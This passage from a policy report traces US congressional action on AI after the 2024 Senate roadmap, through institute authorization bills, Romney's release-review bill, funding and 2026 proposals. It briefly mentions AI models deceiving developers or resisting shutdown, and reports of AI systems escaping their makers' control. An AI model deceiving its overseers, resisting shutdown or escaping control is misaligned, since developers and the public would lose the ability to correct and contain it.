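Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, raised the opposite objection from the one the civil-rights groups made. He liked the plans to train workers, clarify existing rules and measure AI's economic effects, but thought the senators had paired them with measures against "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He was referring to possible export controls on AI systems and the proposal to classify the most dangerous ones, though the senators had asked only for frameworks on both.

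Some of the shadow report's contributors shared his impatience with talk of catastrophe, though they wanted more regulation and he wanted less. Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, told Hendrix that the debate had become stuck on existential threats. She said Congress could already hold hearings on how agencies bought AI and who oversaw it.

The two camps that wanted regulation had more in common than this suggests. Kak and Myers West wanted companies to demonstrate that products were safe before releasing them, and the Center for AI Policy's permits would require that for the most advanced models. The proposals differed in which systems they would cover. A simple tenant-screening program would probably fall into the lowest tier of the Center for AI Policy's draft, which has no requirements. An audit for racial bias, meanwhile, would not reveal whether a model could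 help someone make a biological weapon. The senators could have recommended both approaches, although a Congress with time for only one AI law would have had to choose.

### Where ARI stood

ARI's statement was closest to Tegmark's, except that he asked for regulation and ARI only for legislation that would build on the framework.

Groups that had signed the April letter on NIST funding disagreed about the roadmap. The ACLU, Fight for the Future and the Center for AI Policy condemned it three weeks after the letter, while BSA welcomed the senators' focus on innovation.

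### Whether the senators could have agreed on more

Rumman Chowdhury offered the best defence of the roadmap, that the senators could not have achieved much more in an election year. She told Roll Call that she had expected the shortcomings of a "guidance document" written by a bipartisan group for senators who mostly faced re-election. Only about a third of Senate seats are up at each election, but control of the chamber was at stake and the calendar was short. Even the Center for AI Policy came to accept part of this argument. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2024, conceded that the election made major legislation harder to pass, and it concentrated on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

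Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought the senators had compromised too early. She wrote that the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", already "whittled down by compromise". Negotiations are unlikely to add firm duties that the opening proposal lacks.

The election also does not explain why the senators left out whole subjects. Chowdhury herself thought they should have discussed AI in criminal justice and apps that track women's health. They could have asked a committee to study either subject without agreeing on any rules, as they did for dozens of others.

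## What Congress did next, and the bills ARI backed

ARI began asking Congress for specific laws in July 2024, two months after the roadmap. By December it was supporting a bill that would have let the federal government block the release of a dangerous AI model. When the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, it had not passed that bill, given the AI Safety Institute a legal basis, or met NIST's request for more AI funding.

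### Putting the AI Safety Institute into law

No law established the institute, so a later administration could rename, redirect or close it. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) on 18 April 2024, four weeks before the roadmap came out. Title I would have established the institute in law and set up testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems under controlled conditions. The roadmap cited the bill only for the prize competitions in Title II, but ARI wanted Congress to pass Title I.

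On 29 July, two days before the Senate Commerce Committee considered the bill, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wrote to the leaders of the relevant committees. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) reports that more than 45 organisations signed, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy. The signatories argued that the institute would help experts develop "voluntary standards" and so make AI less risky to adopt. In a passage quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, they warned that without it the United States risked "ceding leadership to other countries".

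The Senate committee approved S. 4178 that week. On 11 September the House Science Committee approved a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu. The bill would have created a centre at NIST to evaluate how robust, resilient and safe AI systems were. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists ARI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its supporters. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would authorize $10 million, according to LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

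Either bill would have made the institute permanent without requiring companies to hand over models for testing. The institute already had voluntary agreements with leading developers. This helps explain why the companies whose models it would test were willing to support the bills.

ARI and the trade association sent a second letter in October, this time with more than 60 signatories. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Brad Carson called authorization "the single most important AI policy" lawmakers could pass before the end of the year. He too emphasised voluntary standards.

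GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists Schumer, Rounds and Young among the sponsors of S. 4178, so three of the roadmap's four authors eventually backed the whole bill. But Cantwell did not formally report it to the Senate until 18 December. It went onto the Senate's calendar that day, making it eligible for a vote with about two weeks left in the Congress, and FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows no later action. The House bill got no further than its committee, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Both bills expired when the Congress ended.

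The two chambers would also have had to agree on a single text. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) found that the bills differed even on which official should set up the new body. The Senate version gave the job to "the Director" without specifying which one. Lawmakers could have fixed this quickly, but they had left themselves little time.

### Twelve bills for the end of the session

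After the November election, ARI published a list of twelve bills for Congress to take up before the new members arrived. MacKenzie writes in *The Lame Duck Dozen* that ARI chose bills that a committee had approved, that members of both parties sponsored, and that would cost less than $50 million each. Doug Calidas, ARI's head of government affairs, said the bills "should be layups."

S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 came first on the list. The other ten covered a wide range of subjects:

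- **Deepfakes.** The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexual images that others had made of them without consent.
- **China and export controls.** The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet. The Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act would restrict American investment in sensitive technologies abroad.
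- **Biosecurity and AI failures.** One bill would have NIST develop standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Another would improve the reporting and tracking of security flaws in AI systems.
- **Standards, education and research.** Four bills would support American participation in setting technical standards, AI education, training for people who work on trustworthy AI, and research at a wider range of universities.
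- **Energy.** The Energy Permitting Reform Act would speed up approval of energy projects.

Some of these bills would have created legal duties for cloud companies, investors and others, but none would have required a developer to test a frontier model before release. ARI had chosen bills that it thought could pass quickly, so the list reflects its tactics more than the full range of what it wanted.

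Congress considered several of the same ideas again in 2026. That June, the House Science Committee approved new bills on AI education, the workforce for trustworthy AI, and the voluntary reporting of AI flaws. The last of these, the committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would direct NIST to support a national database of vulnerabilities and failures.

Congress passed laws on two subjects on ARI's list. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. In December 2025, Congress used its annual defence law to limit American investment in Chinese AI and other advanced technologies. Both subjects had strong supporters well before ARI published its list, and neither law deals with testing frontier models.

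### A bill that would have bound developers

On 19 December 2024, Republican Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616; U.S. Congress, 2024). None of the five had co-written the roadmap. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official.

The bill applied to models available in the United States whose developers used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train them, 100 times the starting threshold in the Center for AI Policy's draft. A model also had to be general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. At least every two years, the commerce secretary would recommend any changes to this definition based on what models could do. This approach was close to the roadmap's idea of using proxy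 metrics until capability tests improved, but the bill's rules would be compulsory.

Release would work as follows:

1. The office would design a test of whether a model made chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats more likely than they would be without it. As a baseline, officials would estimate what a person could do without such a model.
2. Before releasing a model, the developer would run the test, send in the results and notify the office.
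3. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days.
4. If the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk, the office could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Companies that broke other rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Developers would have to follow security standards to protect their model weights. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers, much as ARI had proposed at its launch. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

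MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* quotes Carson calling the bill "the first comprehensive legislation we've seen" on existential risks from AI. ARI said the bill would guard against both misuse and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. That description was generous, because the bill barred the office from requiring tests for anything except the five listed threats. A model's tendency to deceive its developers or resist shutdown would matter only if it contributed to one of those threats.

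The bill had other gaps. It defined deployment as giving people outside the company access, so the release review would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally. Developers would run the main test themselves, and the bill did not expressly require them to wait for a review to finish before releasing a model, though it allowed the commerce secretary to set timelines by regulation.

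Still, the bill went much further than the roadmap, which had called only for a framework on pre-deployment evaluation. The Center for AI Policy, which had dismissed the roadmap, "strongly commends" the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. The center and ARI had disagreed about the roadmap, but both supported this attempt to bind developers.

The senators had introduced their bill about two weeks before the Congress ended, too late to pass it. Carson called it a "launchpad" for the next Congress. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action after the bill's introduction, and Romney retired from the Senate in January.

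### The money

The Senate committee had approved the $47.7 million for NIST's AI work, but the House proposal would have given NIST as a whole $83.5 million less than the agency requested, according to Robusto's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*. The two chambers had not settled the difference by January 2025 and never did so in a regular budget. In March 2025 Congress passed a continuing resolution, a law that mostly keeps agencies at the previous year's funding, for the rest of the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that even the armed forces spent that whole year under temporary or extended funding, for the first time.

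For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the institute up to $10 million, the same as in 2024. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Congress also fell short of the $32 billion goal. By January 2025 it had not passed the emergency appropriation that the roadmap called for. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 reached only about a tenth of the target.

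Congress never provided enough new money to show whether the $32 billion would pay for safety work or mainly help large technology companies, so the dispute over who would benefit remains unsettled. The roadmap's endorsement was not enough to secure funding for safety work. The institute's budget stayed flat even though a Senate committee and more than 90 organisations backed a much smaller request.

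### Whether the roadmap helped or delayed legislation

Committees approved AI bills in the months after the roadmap, as its supporters can point out, but these bills might have advanced at the same speed without it. S. 4178 already existed in April 2024, and senators had introduced the CREATE AI Act, on shared computing power for researchers, in 2023. The House Science Committee approved its version of that act by voice vote in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The House also had its own AI task force.

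Neither they nor the three election bills that Schumer had supported became law in that Congress. Heinrich and Rounds were still pursuing parts of the plan in 2026, when lawmakers reintroduced the AI Grand Challenges Act, as FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes* reports. Another bill before Congress that year, the American Leadership in AI Act, again combined the research computing resource with prize competitions.

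The critics' claim that the forums and the roadmap delayed regulation is also hard to prove. The next Congress held no such forums, and by December 2026 it too had passed no safety law for frontier models. This suggests that the senators' process was not the main obstacle, although the comparison is imperfect because the Senate majority had changed and the president opposed strict rules. In 2024, the election, the short calendar and the differences between the two chambers could each have stopped the bills even without the roadmap.

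### The institute without a law

In June 2025 the second Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) without action by Congress. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would focus more on AI's commercial potential while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

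The institute changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with companies. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

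The centre's leadership has been unstable. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the administration had hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the replacement resigned a few months later. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer ties might bring it more influence and money.

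These events strengthen the case ARI made in 2024 for putting the institute into law. A statute could have fixed its duties and made it harder to abolish, though it would not have guaranteed stable leadership or a larger budget. The institute also survived a change of president without a statute.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to give the centre a legal basis and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal year 2032. He called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, then withdrew it and left the amount for later negotiation. The committee also voted 29–0 to put the research computing resource into law. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*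 (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Federal law at the end of 2026

No federal law requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, or lets the government block a model's release for failing such a test. General laws, such as export controls and consumer protection rules, still apply to these companies. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside evaluators they choose. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said how it will check that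 they comply.

Congress has binding proposals to consider. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Republican Scott Franklin introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with duties that depend on the developer's size. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they pressed for a vote in September. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

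The main dispute is now over what states would have to give up in return for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden many state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group criticized it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Our Priorities*, Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes overriding state rules "until and unless strong federal guardrails provide adequate safeguards".

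ARI also wants Congress to put CAISI into law and to protect employees of frontier AI companies who warn about dangers. It still favours a voluntary database of AI incidents, as it did in June 2024. But it now also wants to make reporting on the largest models mandatory and to require developers to have advanced systems evaluated for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

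Some parts of the industry are also asking for federal rules. Two days after the November 2026 election, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Chamber of Progress, the technology lobby that had welcomed the roadmap in 2024, had asked the incoming Congress for such rules. That Congress takes office in January 2027 under Democratic control.
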